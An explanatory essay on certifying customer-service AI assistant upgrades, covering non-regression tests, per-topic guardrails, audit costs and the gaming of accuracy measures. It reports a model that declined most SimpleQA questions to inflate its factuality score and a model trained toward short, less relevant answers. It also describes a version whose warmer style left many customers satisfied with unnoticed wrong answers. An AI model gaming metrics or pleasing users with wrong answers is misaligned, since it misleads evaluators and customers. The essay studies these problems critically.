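Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a new model that was better on 31 groups of questions but worse on one, where its score fell by 0.022 when 0.020 was allowed. A rule of the weaker kind allowed its release in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for a non-inferiority test. Releasing this model would have done little harm, since it was barely over the limit. But in a separate calculation with a drop of 0.20, a limit of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10, the weaker rule still allowed release 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority test less than 0.1%.

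Error rates should be checked by topic because the overall rate can improve while an important topic gets worse. Suppose refund questions make up 10% of the total, and their error rate rises from 15% to 25% while the rate for everything else falls from 4% to 2.5%. The overall rate falls from 5.1% to about 4.8%. The company should set a guardrail for each topic where errors are expensive. Requiring a version to pass every guardrail doesn't make a bad release more likely, but it makes a good version more likely to fail by chance. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 51% chance of passing all three.

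The company also needs a guardrail for confident errors, because a version can pass the test on material errors and still make its errors harder to notice, as candidate 2 did in the earlier A/B test.

When a version fails, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the old one and using new data for the next attempt. In their simulations, a team that tried 100 harmful candidates on the same data, without correcting for the number of attempts, released one of them 97.5% of the time.

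Version B fails, but the company could keep some of its gains by having staff check all refund drafts instead of a fifth. If 10,000 of the monthly cases are about refunds, the extra checks would take 400 hours, leaving 1,600 of the 2,000 hours saved. The company could then audit that arrangement as a new candidate.

### Objections to giving accuracy a veto

Audits are slow and expensive. If a new version is exactly as accurate as version A, an audit needs about 5,900 answers from each version to give the new one an 80% chance of passing with a one-point margin. Giving both versions the same questions reduces this to roughly 1,200 questions, if each version gets 1% of them wrong that the other gets right. Checking both versions' answers at half an hour each still takes 1,200 hours and costs $36,000. If the new version is better, customers keep getting worse answers during the audit. In an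 experiment by Zhang and colleagues on real digit-recognition data, the test never approved a new model because there was too little data.

But the company pays for the audit once per release, while a saving like version B's recurs every month. It can also reuse the right answers in later audits. A much smaller audit can detect a large drop in accuracy, and a prepared set of questions with known answers costs little to run. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes statistical tests that can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3% on benchmarks of this kind. The objection is stronger for small firms. A shop with 1,000 cases a month would save only $600 a month from version B and can't justify a $36,000 audit. It would do better to limit the assistant to questions where errors do little harm or customers can test the answer immediately.

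Satisfaction also matters in its own right. Version B leaves about 4,600 more customers satisfied each month, and it seems arrogant to tell them they are mistaken about the service they received. People leave companies that treat them badly, and a correct answer helps little if the customer can't understand it. If each additional satisfied customer is worth $5, version B gains another $23,000 a month, and the break-even cost of an undetected error rises to about $16.

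However, nearly all of the additional satisfied customers have wrong answers they haven't noticed. The number of these customers rises from 1,600 under version A to about 6,050 under version B, while the number of other satisfied customers rises only from 76,600 to 76,800. In the simulated shop studied by Liang and colleagues, ratings of the misleading chatbot fell sharply once buyers learned what they had bought. Version B's warmer style may still be worth keeping, so the company should try it with more accurate answers.

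A stricter assistant might also drive people to a worse one. A customer who gets no answer from a shop's assistant may ask a general chatbot that was never given the shop's returns policy. Rao and colleagues note that employees sometimes use AI services on personal accounts even when they have an approved tool, so their employer can't monitor the answers. The company's measured error rate could then fall while people get more wrong answers overall.

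Whether this happens depends on which questions the assistant declines. In the earlier comparison, the cautious assistant declined 15 questions out of 100, and the one that always answered got nine of those 15 wrong. Sending those questions elsewhere would make matters worse only if the other source was wrong more than 60% of the time. If the assistant declined questions at random instead, a source that was wrong more than 12% of the time would make matters worse. The company should audit the answers the assistant would have given to a sample of the questions it declined, and offer customers whose questions are declined a person to talk to.

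### How teams can game accuracy measures

The consultancy EY has seen support agents send surveys only to happy customers and hang up early to shorten their handle time. At one large retailer, employees scanned the codes on receipts and filled in the satisfaction surveys themselves. People would be tempted to manipulate accuracy scores in similar ways if bonuses or launches depended on them.

The easiest way to raise an accuracy score is to say less. "Return limits vary, so please see our terms" contains no error but doesn't answer the question. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes that measures based only on the share of claims that are correct favour short, less detailed answers. True but irrelevant claims also raise that share. When *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trained a model on this measure alone, the share of correct claims rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the new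 answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, apparently because some of the facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with refusals. One model declined most SimpleQA questions, which raised its score because the measure excluded refusals. Grading completeness and reporting the useful-answer rate would reveal both problems.

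A team can also lower the error rate by changing what counts as an error. If 12 of the 36 errors in version B's audit were missing conditions, and the team decided that omissions don't count, the rate would fall from 9% to 6% without any change to the answers. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) found that, on a test of how well models follow instructions, the same model upgrade looked 3.9 percentage points worse under strict scoring and 0.04 points worse under loose scoring. When a company has a good reason to change its definition, it should regrade an old sample so that the figures remain comparable.

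Leaving difficult topics out of the sample also lowers the measured error rate. In the earlier audit, excluding refund questions would reduce it from 5.1% to 4%.

People whose bonus depends on a launch should therefore not choose the sample, the definition of an error or the margin. Spotify sets some guardrails centrally for each part of its app so that individual teams can't accidentally skip them, according to its *Guardrail metric*. The Canada Revenue Agency gave accuracy and completeness only 9% of an agent's appraisal score, but penalizing every mistake heavily could lead staff to hide errors or refuse difficult cases. It is safer to reward clerks for reporting errors, including their own, and to use planted errors mainly to judge the review process.

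### Standards and guidance

No published standard specifies how accurate a company's assistant must be or how to prove its accuracy. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They found no trusted standards for monitoring AI systems in use, and they list missing or costly ground truth among the main obstacles. Their report describes problems but doesn't give instructions for solving them. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* contrasts this gap with the EU's AI Act, which legally requires monitoring after release for some systems. That requirement is aimed at high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to cover a shoe shop's returns chatbot.

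Contact-centre standards are more specific. COPC, which certifies customer service operations, separates errors that affect the customer, the business and legal compliance. COPC's *Improve Your Customer Experience* gives an example in which the overall quality score was 86%, but only 60% of interactions were free of errors critical to the customer. Every interaction complied with the law, which helped raise the average.

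COPC extended its standard to AI in February 2026 (Colvin, 2026, *COPC Inc. Announces the New COPC Customer Experience (CX) Standard, Release 8.0*). The new version applies the same performance standards to staff and technology (COPC's *Key Updates at a glance*). It requires companies to take people or systems out of service if they make frequent errors, until the problem is fixed. It also requires regular audits of knowledge bases, which could catch an outdated returns page. All COPC certifications will use the new version from January 2027 (COPC's *Release 8.0 Frequently Asked Questions*).

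COPC recommends using satisfaction data to decide which errors are critical to the customer. This works for errors that customers notice. One COPC client found that inaccurate information was the main cause of dissatisfaction, and satisfaction rose by 30 points after the client changed its approach. But the method could fail to count unnoticed errors as critical. *What to Check Before AI Handles Your Next Customer* (Tropeano, 2026), also from COPC, suggests risk measures such as failed escalations and complaints, but none that checks accuracy directly.

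COPC advises judging a conversation by whether it solved the customer's problem. By this test, *AI Quality Monitoring in Contact Centers* (McNair and Webber, 2026) would count a correctly refused refund as a failure, because the customer leaves without the money. Counting refusals this way can reveal a bad policy, but it would mark down the clerk's conversation with the boots customer on day 26, while the chatbot's false promise could pass. A company that uses this test should also score the accuracy of every audited answer, whether or not the customer was happy with it.
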